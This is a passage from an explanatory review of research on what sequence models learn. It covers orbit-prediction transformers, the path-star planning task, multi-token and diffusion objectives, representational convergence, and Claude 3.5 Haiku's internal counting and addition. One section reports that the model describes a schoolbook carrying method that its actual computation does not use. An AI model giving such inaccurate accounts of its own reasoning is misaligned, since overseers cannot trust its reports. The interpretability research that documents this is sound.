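Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues think this is because errors accumulate when the network builds on its own predictions. A small error in continuous coordinates would shift the next input slightly and cause a larger error at the following step. The predicted planet often fell into the Sun or flew off. Bins would limit this accumulation because each output has to be one of a fixed set of positions.

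They therefore added random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target:

loss = sum over steps of ‖next position − prediction from (past positions + σ × noise)‖²

This teaches the network to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs. The orbits had average radii of roughly 0.5 to 2, and a noise level of σ = 0.1 worked best. When the noise level and the number of bins were both tuned, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data. Without noise, bins could still predict better when there was a lot of data, which may be why Vafa and colleagues preferred them.

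This comparison changes the objective as well as the input. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct bin, so the penalty is the same whether the rest of the probability is on a neighbouring bin or a distant one. Squared error grows with distance, so it builds the geometry of space into the loss. The improvement could come from the input, the loss, the noise or some combination. The comparison does show that the original form of next-token prediction was a poor choice for this problem, even though it produced accurate forecasts.

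### Two positions or a hundred

Even with continuous coordinates, the transformer did not learn a precise representation of force when its context included the whole past orbit. Newton's method needs only the current and previous positions, so Liu and colleagues limited the transformer's context and compared a context of two positions with one of 100.

They trained linear probes on activity throughout each network. To detect a Newtonian model, they probed for the strength of the force and its x and y components. To detect a Keplerian one, they probed for the lengths of the ellipse's long and short axes and for the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points along the long axis and corresponds to (e₁, e₂) in the equation for the ellipse. For each quantity they took the best result from any layer, with approximately these R² values:

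| Context | Force | Shape and direction of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Contexts of intermediate length gave intermediate results.

The two cases used the same data, loss and target and differed only in the number of past positions, so this comparison is much cleaner than the one between bins and continuous coordinates. Every star in these data had the same mass, so the position and velocity at one moment determine the whole ellipse, and the position alone determines the force. Either network could in principle have calculated both sets of quantities precisely, so missing information alone does not explain the difference.

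Liu and colleagues describe the short-context network as Newtonian because force is so easy to read from it. Rearranging the step formula suggests a more modest explanation:

acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

The acceleration is a weighted sum of three consecutive positions, so a linear probe can recover it from any vector that holds all three in linear form. A network that accurately predicts the next position from the previous two could easily contain such a vector. The probe would then find the force even if the network had never calculated it from an inverse-square law. Only an intervention on the represented force could rule this out, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they used only linear probes.

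The label "Keplerian" has better support, because the size and direction of an ellipse are not simple by-products of predicting the next point. But the evidence for it also comes only from probes.

A long context does not always lead to a global method. Kantamneni and colleagues trained transformers on a mass oscillating on a spring, with up to 64 earlier states as context. They concluded that the networks infer a matrix from these states and multiply the latest state by it to predict the next, which is a step-by-step method. Each state included velocity as well as position, so the latest one contained everything about the motion except the properties of the spring. The method a transformer tends to learn therefore seems to depend on the form of the input as well as the length of the context.

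In the orbit experiments, longer contexts also gave lower prediction errors. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise. If two positions are each off by 0.1 and are 0.2 time units apart, the velocity calculated from them is off by about 0.7, while a planet at distance 1 moves at a speed of only 1. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out much of this error. The Keplerian network made more accurate predictions than the Newtonian one.

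### Extra objectives with the original tokens

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept next-token prediction, the 7,000 bins and the long context, and added other training signals. In one version, the network was also trained to output each planet's angular momentum, which is constant along an orbit, a fact equivalent to Kepler's law of equal areas. The average squared error over 128 predicted steps fell from 1.08 to 0.14 AU², although the network didn't use the extra output to make forecasts. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the error without the extra signal varied greatly between random seeds.

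Another version predicted positions relative to the star and learned how its internal vectors should change from one moment to the next, much as next-latent prediction does. Christou and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 25 known forces per orbit. The average cosine between the predicted and true force directions, which would be 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the plain network. These results, from one training run of each network, suggest that one can improve what a network learns about force without giving up tokens or shortening the context. However, the predictions were still far from Newton's law.

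### Whether locality answers the criticism

Vafa and colleagues mainly claimed that a transformer can predict orbits extremely well without acquiring a bias towards Newtonian mechanics. Liu and colleagues' results mostly support this. Their transformer did not represent force precisely until they limited its input to the last two positions, and they chose two because they knew that Newton's equation needs no more. The conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* says that biases like this restriction need little knowledge of the law, "but without them, it is impossible to learn".

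Liu and colleagues' results do count against a broader pessimism about transformers. Restricting the network to the recent past was enough to make force almost perfectly readable from it, though this restriction contains nothing about gravity or inverse squares and is much weaker than writing the law into the architecture. Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune the network on small datasets to see how it extrapolates, so it is unknown whether it would pass Vafa and colleagues' test.

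In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (2026), a blog post about the research, Liu also reinterprets the original failure, arguing that "world models are not unique" and that the transformer had learned Kepler's model instead of Newton's. This reasonably describes the network with continuous coordinates and a long context. But the network Vafa and colleagues trained may not have learned Kepler's model, since it took tokens as input, and its map of space was one of the things Liu and colleagues had set out to repair.

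Many tasks depend on distant information, so Liu does not recommend a hard limit on context as a general remedy. Liu instead proposes either giving some attention heads a local view while others see the full context, or training on a wider range of physical systems. Training on more kinds of systems would change which predictors achieve a low loss. In a system where three bodies pull strongly on one another, a predictor that continues ellipses would soon make large errors, while one that calculates forces could stay accurate for longer.

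## A path-finding task that next-token training fails, and what other objectives change

The taxi and orbit networks predicted well on familiar data, but researchers disagreed about what the networks had learned. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a small planning task on which models trained to predict the next token do no better than guessing, even on test examples of the same kind as the training examples.

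### Five arms and one decision

The task, called path-star, uses a graph in which several arms of equal length extend from a central node. The network reads a shuffled list of the graph's edges, followed by the centre and a goal at the end of one arm. It must output the path from the centre to the goal. The node numbers are random in each graph, so remembering particular nodes doesn't help.

Suppose the centre is 50 and there are five arms:

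- 50 → 12 → 7 → 83 → 31
- 50 → 64 → 20 → 5 → 96
- 50 → 38 → 71 → 44 → 18
- 50 → 9 → 55 → 27 → 60
- 50 → 86 → 3 → 49 → 72

If the goal is 18, the answer is 50, 38, 71, 44, 18. The network is given only the 20 separate edges in random order, such as 71 → 44, 50 → 9 and 20 → 5. Five edges leave the centre, 50, and the edge from 50 to 38 doesn't show whether it leads towards 18. It is easiest to check by working backwards: 44 leads to 18, 71 leads to 44, and 38 leads to 71. The network has to make these three lookups before it outputs its first step.

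During next-token training, the network can predict the rest of the answer without doing this work because it is always given the correct earlier tokens, a practice called teacher-forcing. To predict what follows 50, 38, 71, it can find the one edge that starts at 71 and copy the node at its other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

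Copying works for every step except the first. A network that copies perfectly and guesses the first step has a loss of ln 5, or 1.61 nats, on that step and zero on the other three, an average of 0.40. Always choosing the right arm would bring the average to zero, so the real solution is better under the training objective, but gradient descent doesn't find it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks on 200,000 graphs until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs with five arms, a small transformer found the right path 19.1% of the time, a pretrained GPT-2 19.4%, and Mamba, a network that carries a running state forward, 20.2%. With two arms, accuracy was about 49%. The networks had evidently memorised the first steps for their training graphs without learning how to choose an arm on a new graph. When given a random neighbour of the centre as the first step, they followed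 that arm to its end at least 99.5% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

### A failure of training, not of generation

Once a network can copy the later steps, it can learn to trace an arm backwards only from the loss on the first step, and that loss falls only when the whole trace is right. Suppose the trace has three stages and the network could use any of ten lookup operations at each. If only one of the 1,000 combinations gives the right first step, getting two stages right lowers the loss no more than getting none right. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the search grows exponentially with the length of the arm. The assumptions matter, because a network that tended to repeat the same operation at every stage would have only ten possibilities to try.

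GPT-2 trained to predict only the first step reached 18.9% accuracy, so the first step is hard to learn even when there is nothing to copy. Copying is harmful because the network uses it to predict the later steps, which could otherwise have helped it learn to trace an arm.

This differs from Alaswad and colleagues' account of accumulating errors, which assumes that training has produced a good next-token predictor. In path-star, training produces a bad predictor, which fails at the first step. Given the correct first step, the small transformer almost always completed the path, even with arms of 40 nodes.

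Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the two failures need different remedies, because software that checks a model's output and backtracks can correct occasional mistakes but cannot repair a predictor that never learned the task. With five arms, such software could still try one arm after another until a path ended at the goal, but the software would then be choosing the arm, and the network would be no better at it than before.

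### Reversed paths and hidden prefixes

Bachmann and Nagarajan tried two remedies. In the first, the network outputs the path backwards, starting from the goal, so that every step takes a single lookup. In the second, called teacherless training, they replace the correct earlier steps with an uninformative dummy token. The network then has to predict the whole path at once from the graph, the centre and the goal. These are the accuracies on new graphs with five arms:

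| Training | Small transformer | GPT-2 large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| Next token, path reversed | 100% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Teacherless | 0.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

Reversing the path keeps the next-token objective and changes only the order of the tokens, so the original failure depends on both the objective and the order. But this remedy is limited because someone has to know in advance which order makes the problem easy.

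Teacherless training makes copying from earlier steps impossible. GPT-2 learned the steps nearest the goal first, which suggests that it worked backwards without explicit instruction. But the other two networks could not fit even the training data, and GPT-2 failed completely on graphs with two arms of 20 nodes.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same problem affects stories. A novelist may have to plan a late revelation before writing the scenes that prepare for it, but a network in training can predict the revelation from those scenes. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

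### Fixes within next-token training

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) argues that next-token training can learn the path-star task. If it could not, that would be strong evidence against the whole approach. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) had already shown that a transformer that reads from left to right can in principle carry out a solution, but it was still unclear whether training could find one.

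Frydenlund trained small eight-layer transformers on a constant supply of new graphs, which ruled out memorisation. Standard training still failed, even on graphs of nine nodes. But each of these changes made at least some small versions of the task learnable:

- letting the goal be any node on the arm, not just the last
- mixing arms of different lengths
- hiding or replacing some of the correct earlier steps during training
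- training on branching trees and testing on plain arms
- listing the edges of each arm in order, though still mixed with those of other arms

Frydenlund attributes most of these successes to the easier problems that the changes introduce. In the example above, finding the first step takes one lookup if the goal is 71 and two if it is 44, and the network can build on what it learned from the shorter problem. The original task contains only the hardest version. The network can still copy every later step when the goal or the length varies, so preventing copying is not essential.

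All five changes keep the next-token objective. Frydenlund also tried other objectives. One trained the network, at each position, to rank all the remaining steps of the correct arm above other nodes, with nearer steps ranked higher. This worked better than two simpler ways of predicting several future tokens.

In one experiment, the networks had to pair the first node of each arm with the node at its end before answering. They learned to list the first nodes in numerical order but usually failed to identify the end nodes, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Following an arm from a given node involves no choice, so the difficulty seems to lie in chaining several lookups rather than in planning itself.

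The fixes are fragile. Frydenlund tested graphs with two to five arms of 5 to 15 nodes, and every method stopped working as the graphs grew. With settings close to those of Bachmann and Nagarajan, varying the goal succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs. Frydenlund also acknowledges being unable to explain why the network needs the easier problems. The results show that next-token training can learn path-star, though it may still learn such tasks inefficiently.

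### A graph stored in the weights

In both sets of experiments, the network receives a new graph in every prompt. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) instead used one very large, fixed path-star graph, which the network had to store in its weights. In some training examples, the network received a node and had to produce a neighbour. Together, these examples covered every edge in both directions. In others, it received the node at the end of an arm and had to produce the path to it from the centre. The researchers tested the network on arms whose full paths it had never seen.

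Next-token training succeeded here, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes with paths of 6 to 10 steps. It still succeeded when the researchers removed every step after the first from the path examples, leaving only edges and the first steps of 75% of the paths for training. On the remaining paths, the network's accuracy on the first step reached 100% for some graphs. Mamba also succeeded.

To explain this, Noroozizadeh and colleagues contrast two ways of storing a graph. Let v(a) be the vector for node a. In an associative memory, the vectors are arbitrary, and a separate matrix W records which nodes are neighbours:

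score for b after a = v(a) · W v(b)

Finding the first step then takes one lookup for every node on the arm, just as it does when the graph is in the prompt. In a geometric memory, the arrangement of the vectors carries the information:

score for b after a = v(a) · v(b)

If all the nodes on an arm have similar vectors, the network can replace a chain of lookups with a single comparison, choosing the neighbour of the centre whose vector is closest to the goal's.

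The trained networks had this kind of geometry. The vectors for an arm's first and last nodes were closer to each other than to the vectors for nodes on other arms, including on arms whose paths the network had never seen. The pattern appeared even in networks trained only on single edges. When the researchers froze the vectors at their random starting values, networks could still memorise edges but failed at path-finding.

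The objective does not require this geometry, since a table of neighbours predicts the edges equally well. The geometry is also no easier to find. On a tiny graph, a network with frozen vectors memorised the edges in two steps of gradient descent, whereas the geometry took about 100. It also appeared without weight decay, and in networks with more than enough capacity to store a table. In a simpler two-layer model, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the geometry to gradient descent's tendency to favour a graph's broad patterns over its local details. Why it arises in transformers is still an open question.

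The two versions of path-star therefore have the same objective but opposite results. They test somewhat different capabilities, because a network that has memorised one graph has not learned a procedure for new ones.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Frydenlund's ranking objective is one way to make a network look further ahead. The more common way is multi-token prediction, which adds a loss for each of the next K tokens:

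loss = −ln P(next token) − ln P(token after that) − … − ln P(Kth token ahead)

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies how multi-token prediction changes a network's internal vectors. During training, small extra layers turn the vector at the current position into predictions of later tokens. The researchers then discard these layers, and the network generates text one token at a time as usual.

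They trained six-layer transformers to find routes on 100-node graphs, then compared the vectors of routes that had different next moves but the same move after that. After next-token training on a street-like graph, these vectors were no more similar than random pairs. After two-token training, their cosine similarity was 0.21 higher than that of random pairs. So the extra objective gives situations with a shared future more similar vectors, which is part of what a belief state requires.

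It can also lead a network to treat different situations as similar when it should distinguish them. In a five-node example, the training data contain only the routes A → C → E and B → D → E. Two-token training rewards a network at A for predicting E two steps ahead. Both C and D lead to E, so strengthening a move from A to D also lowers the loss, although no such move exists. Zhong and colleagues found this in a small linear model.

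On the street-like graph, the total probability of legal moves fell from 99.8% with next-token training to 98.9% with four-token training. At those rates, the chance that 20 sampled moves in a row are all legal falls from about 96% to 80%. To limit this drop, Zhong and colleagues added two terms to the training objective. One pulls each predicted future vector towards the vector the network actually produces at that position, much as next-latent prediction does. The other pulls it towards the stored vector of the correct token. With both terms, the total probability of legal moves was 99.4%.

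They also trained larger networks on the shortest-route version of the Manhattan taxi data. In the detour column, each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by another legal one:

| Objective | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.108 | 0.357 | 0.210 | 69.2% |
| Next four tokens | 0.119 | 0.298 | 0.195 | 70.8% |
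| Next eight tokens | 0.114 | 0.293 | 0.182 | 71.6% |
| Next eight tokens, extra terms | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.201 | 73.3% |

Predicting more tokens made the network slightly more robust but worse at telling different states apart, and the extra terms only partly reversed this. All the gains are small. In the earlier taxi experiments, switching from noisy shortest routes to random ones raised compression far more, so on this task the data seem to matter much more than the objective.

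### Retraining a language model to fill in blanks

Masked diffusion is a bigger change of objective. During training, a random share of the tokens in a text are replaced with blanks, and the network predicts the missing tokens from the remaining tokens on both sides. In "the train leaves from ___ nine", for instance, the word after the blank helps identify the missing word. To generate text, the network starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds.

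Developers have converted existing next-token models to this objective instead of training new ones. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two such models with the originals: Dream, which comes from Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA, which comes from LLaMA-2-7B. They used four tasks. In two, the earlier text is enough to find the answer:

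- Names: complete a sentence with the right one of two people.
- Years: name a year later than one in the prompt.

In the other two, the answer depends on the whole sequence:

- Countdown: combine given numbers into a sum that reaches a target.
- Infilling: supply a missing phrase that fits the text before and after it.

For each task, Kong and colleagues selected 500 examples that both the original and the converted model got right. They estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the answer, kept the top 1,000 in each model, and calculated the average layer of the components involved, weighted by their contribution. The numbers of shared connections below follow from the overlap ratios they report:

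| Task | Models | Shared connections, of 1,000 | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Qwen, Dream | about 320 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Names | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | about 160 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Years | Qwen, Dream | about 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Years | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | about 100 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen, Dream | about 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | about 60 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
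| Infilling | Qwen, Dream | about 370 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | about 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves much of the old circuitry for tasks that need only the earlier text, and rebuilds it for tasks that need the whole sequence. In both pairs, the important components moved by about 9 to 12 layers on Countdown and infilling, and by less than 6 on the other tasks, which supports this conclusion. The connections between components fit it less well, because Qwen and Dream shared more of them on infilling than on names.

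Interventions confirmed that some of these structures affected performance. Removing the shared connections reduced accuracy on names to 28.1%, while removing an equal number of other connections left it at 92.4%. Removing the early-layer structures reduced performance on Countdown much more than removing random or late-layer ones. Dream also solved more of the Countdown problems than Qwen, 47.7% compared with 23.6%.

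These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the objective, because conversion also adds new training data and lets each position use information from later ones, which next-token models cannot do. Kong and colleagues therefore attribute the differences to the conversion as a whole. A fairer test would also train a copy of the original model on the same extra data with next-token prediction.

### Whether different objectives lead to similar representations

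Changing the objective can rebuild a network's circuits, but networks with different objectives may still come to represent the world in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues argued that networks trained with different objectives, on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. On their view, images and text are both partial records of the same underlying reality, and larger networks and more varied training bring the networks' representations closer together.

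Part of the evidence comes from comparing which items each model places close together. Researchers give a vision model a set of images and a language model their captions. For each image, they find the ten other images that the vision model places closest to it, and the ten other captions that the language model places closest to its caption. If four of those captions belong to those ten images, the overlap is 0.4. With 1,024 image-caption pairs, chance would give about 0.01. The overlap grows as language models become more capable.

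Another kind of measure compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, including distant ones. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that these global measures favour large networks for two reasons unrelated to convergence. Longer vectors raise the score that unrelated networks get by chance, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score.

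To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and found the score t that only about 5% of shuffles exceeded. They then rescaled the real score s:

corrected score = (s − t) / (1 − t), or zero if s is below t

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one widely used global measure of similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for the overlap of neighbours. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are close together, but find little evidence of convergence on the overall arrangement.

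That conclusion may be too strong. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the correction can itself remove the global trend when researchers apply it to the best match among many layers. In one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85, a drop they could predict from properties of each model without comparing the models. When they compared fixed layers instead, larger language models still tended to score higher. They regard global convergence as an open question.

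Shi and colleagues also examined why the overlap in neighbours collapses on larger sets of inputs, a finding that seemed to weaken the evidence from neighbours. Ten neighbours are 1% of 1,000 inputs but only 0.01% of 100,000, so the larger set tests much finer distinctions. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set, the overlap was nearly stable in several of their tests, which suggests that the overlap collapses at least partly because the larger sets test finer distinctions.

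Researchers also don't agree on what the networks would be converging to. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the networks alone are unlikely to explain the similarity, because a representation depends on the input as well as the network. Two networks could have similar representations partly because the test images and captions are themselves clearly structured.

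The changes that Kong and colleagues found are compatible with two networks placing the same inputs near each other. Similarity measures compare where networks place inputs, whereas circuits are about how a network computes its answer. For example, two networks could place the same captions close together but use different layers to solve a Countdown problem.

The comparisons between vision and language models vary the data and architecture along with the objective, so they cannot show what the objective contributes. Shi and colleagues isolated the objective's effect in a simplified mathematical model of contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell matching pairs of inputs from mismatched ones. They proved that, with enough data, two different contrastive objectives lead to the same ordering of distances but not the same distances. For example, one network might place three inputs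 at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a fourth, while another places them at 1, 4 and 9, so the nearest neighbours are the same in both. But several of the theory's predictions failed in experiments on networks that did not meet the theorem's assumptions.

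## Line breaks, sums and rhymes inside trained language models

Most of the networks described so far learned from games, routes or artificial sequences whose hidden states the researchers knew. The next word in ordinary text can also depend on exact values, such as the length of a line or the answer to a sum, and researchers have looked for these values inside large language models.

The results on line breaks and rhymes, and one of three accounts of addition, come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. It is a commercial chatbot model, so its training continued after next-token prediction, and the later stages may have partly shaped the mechanisms found in it. The other results come from open models such as GPT-J, Pythia, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, apparently in versions that had only been pretrained.

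### Counting characters

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where such a line ends, a model needs a count of the characters already in the line, but its input is a list of token numbers that don't show how long each token is.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability. In one prompt, the limit was 50 characters and the current line had reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten characters with its space and full stop, but only eight remained, and the model gave a line break a probability of 0.79.

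Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's vectors for each character count from 1 to 150, and the averages formed a twisting curve with 95% of its variance in six dimensions. Ten features covered the curve, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters. A linear probe could still read the count from the residual stream with an R² of 0.985, so a probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the model stores the count along a single direction.

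Representing the count in a single dimension would work badly for two reasons. If 150 counts lay along one line, either the vectors for high counts would be enormous or neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart. The model also has to compare the count with the line width, and an attention head compares two vectors by multiplying their components and adding up the results. In one dimension, it would just multiply the two numbers. A count of 42 would score 2,100 against a width of 50 and 4,200 against a width of 100, so the line with more room left would get the higher score.

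Giving each count its own dimension would keep the counts distinct, but it would take up 150 dimensions of a residual stream that has to hold a lot of other information. The vector for 42 would also be as far from the vector for 43 as from the vector for 142, so a small counting error would change the vector completely.

A curve avoids both problems. The simplest example is a circle on which each character takes up 2.4°, so that 150 characters make a full turn. If an attention head rotates the count forward by eight characters before comparing it with the width, the score is

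score = cos(2.4° × (count + 8 − width))

For a count of 42, the score is 1 when the width is 50 and −0.5 when it is 100, so the head responds most strongly near the end of a line. But a width of 51 scores 0.999, almost the same as 50. Networks that use the Clock algorithm for modular addition have the same problem and solve it by using several circles. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the extra dimensions let the curve bend more sharply, which moves nearby counts further apart but also makes some distant counts slightly similar again. Gurnee and colleagues found the same ripples in similarity when they squeezed an ideal arrangement of 150 vectors into five dimensions, so the ripples probably result from tight packing and have little to do with language.

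The attention heads that detect the end of a line work much like the one in this example. The model stores the width of each earlier line at the line break that ended it. The heads rotate the curve of counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. One such head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. But the model usually has about three in a layer, each with a different offset, and their combined output covers the whole range.

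The model then compares the space left on the line with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities nearly at right angles, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. When places in real text were scored using this boundary, a place followed by a line break scored higher than one that wasn't 91% of the time.

Attention heads in the first layer make a rough estimate of the character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and adjust it if the tokens are unusually long or short. Five of these heads together predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers raised this to 0.97.

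### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by deleting the six dimensions from an early layer. The loss changed substantially only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" prompt, they also replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Changing only the six-dimensional part altered whether the model broke the line.

The researchers could also disrupt the model's line-break predictions by changing its input. The string "@@" occurs in records of code changes, where it can mark a new starting point for counting. When they inserted it into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the break properly. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most had a moderate effect, and the few that seriously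 disrupted the prediction mostly came from code.

Because line breaks are common in the training text, the prediction objective rewards counting characters, but it does not require the model to represent the count as a curve in six dimensions. The stored line widths may also be an example of pre-caching, since the width of a finished line hardly helps to predict the first word of the next line but does help with predictions many words later. Gurnee and colleagues did not trace the training gradient, so the pre-caching explanation remains a guess.

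Predicting line breaks does not seem to depend on chatbot training. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work in which line-break prediction was one of the 400 main groups of skills in a Pythia model with only 70 million weights. The follow-up study *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues did not study how a model decides on a width when earlier lines differ in length, or how it handles words of several tokens, and both are less clear.

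### Two routes to a sum

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the same model with a more general method. They trained a substitute for its MLPs that uses 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time and many have a recognisable meaning. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output, and drew the result as a network called an attribution graph.

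The method has large gaps. The substitute does not fully reproduce the model's activity, and the graphs mark what is missing with uninterpretable nodes. It also copies the attention patterns from the original model, so it cannot explain why a head attends to one token and not another. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even the successes they published capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. These tests can establish that a mechanism exists, but not how often the model uses it. According to Neuronpedia, a website for research on model internals, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have replicated and extended the work.

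One of the graphs shows how the model adds 36 and 59. It uses two parallel routes:

- Features for the approximate size of each number lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

Neither route gives the answer by itself, but together they do, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the sum is between 88 and 97 and ends in 5, it must be 95.

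When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before and no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do them through a separate process. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence about the mechanism it used.

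The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active outside written sums, in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. In one reference, the text gave volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and the model had to predict the year. The journal's volumes are numbered from 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Addition can therefore help predict text that looks nothing like arithmetic, and the model reuses the same mechanism in these cases.

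### Heuristics and the helix

Two studies of open models reached apparently opposite conclusions about arithmetic. Both included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models alone does not explain the difference.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, none fine-tuned on arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, they used activation patching to find the components that mattered, then narrowed these down to individual neurons. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to answer most prompts correctly.

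Many of these neurons followed a simple rule. One responded to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raised the score of the correct answer, 158, but also the scores of nearby numbers. Others responded, for instance, when one of the two numbers in the problem fell within a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues propose that the right answer wins because many such rules each add a little to its score. They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule, counting a match when the prompts that fit the rule overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts that activated the neuron.

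They also looked at snapshots from training and found that the heuristics developed gradually and explained most of the model's arithmetic even early on. They saw no sign of the switch that occurs in grokking, where a general method replaces memorised answers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, instead found a single structure. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly. In each model, the vector for a number a was close to a weighted combination of nine quantities: a itself, and

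cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call this a generalised helix. They argue that the models add by rotating it, as in the Clock algorithm. On the circle with T = 10, for example, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, or one and a half turns, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with T = 100, the same addition gives the position of 95.

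To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they patched a vector for a into a sum with a different first number and measured how much the score of the correct answer for a rose. They compared the full vector with the nine-part helix and with the nine dimensions in which the vectors vary most:

| Task | Full vector | Nine main dimensions | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
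| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the helix preserved most of the effect of the full vector. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order did not, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. But the helix did worse than the nine main dimensions on three of the six tasks, which suggests that the models also use other information about numbers.

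The evidence for the Clock algorithm is weaker than the evidence for the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark rely mainly on finding a helix for a + b at the last token of the prompt. The Pizza algorithm also produces information about a + b on several circles, so finding a + b in this form does not show which algorithm produced it.

The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. The line-break study described the same activity both as ten features with overlapping ranges and as one continuous curve. Similarly, neurons that each respond to a range of answers, or to answers with a particular last digit, could together read and write a helix. The routes that Lindsey and colleagues found also resemble parts of the helix, since its circle with T = 10 gives the last digit and its line gives the approximate size.

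The studies still disagree about how organised the computation is. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a sequence of steps in GPT-J, in which attention heads bring the two numbers together, some MLPs combine them, and later MLPs read off the answer. The graph for 36 + 59 falls between the two, because its features are narrow rules that feed into one another in order. None of the three studies found the school method of carrying digits.

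### A rhyme chosen before the line

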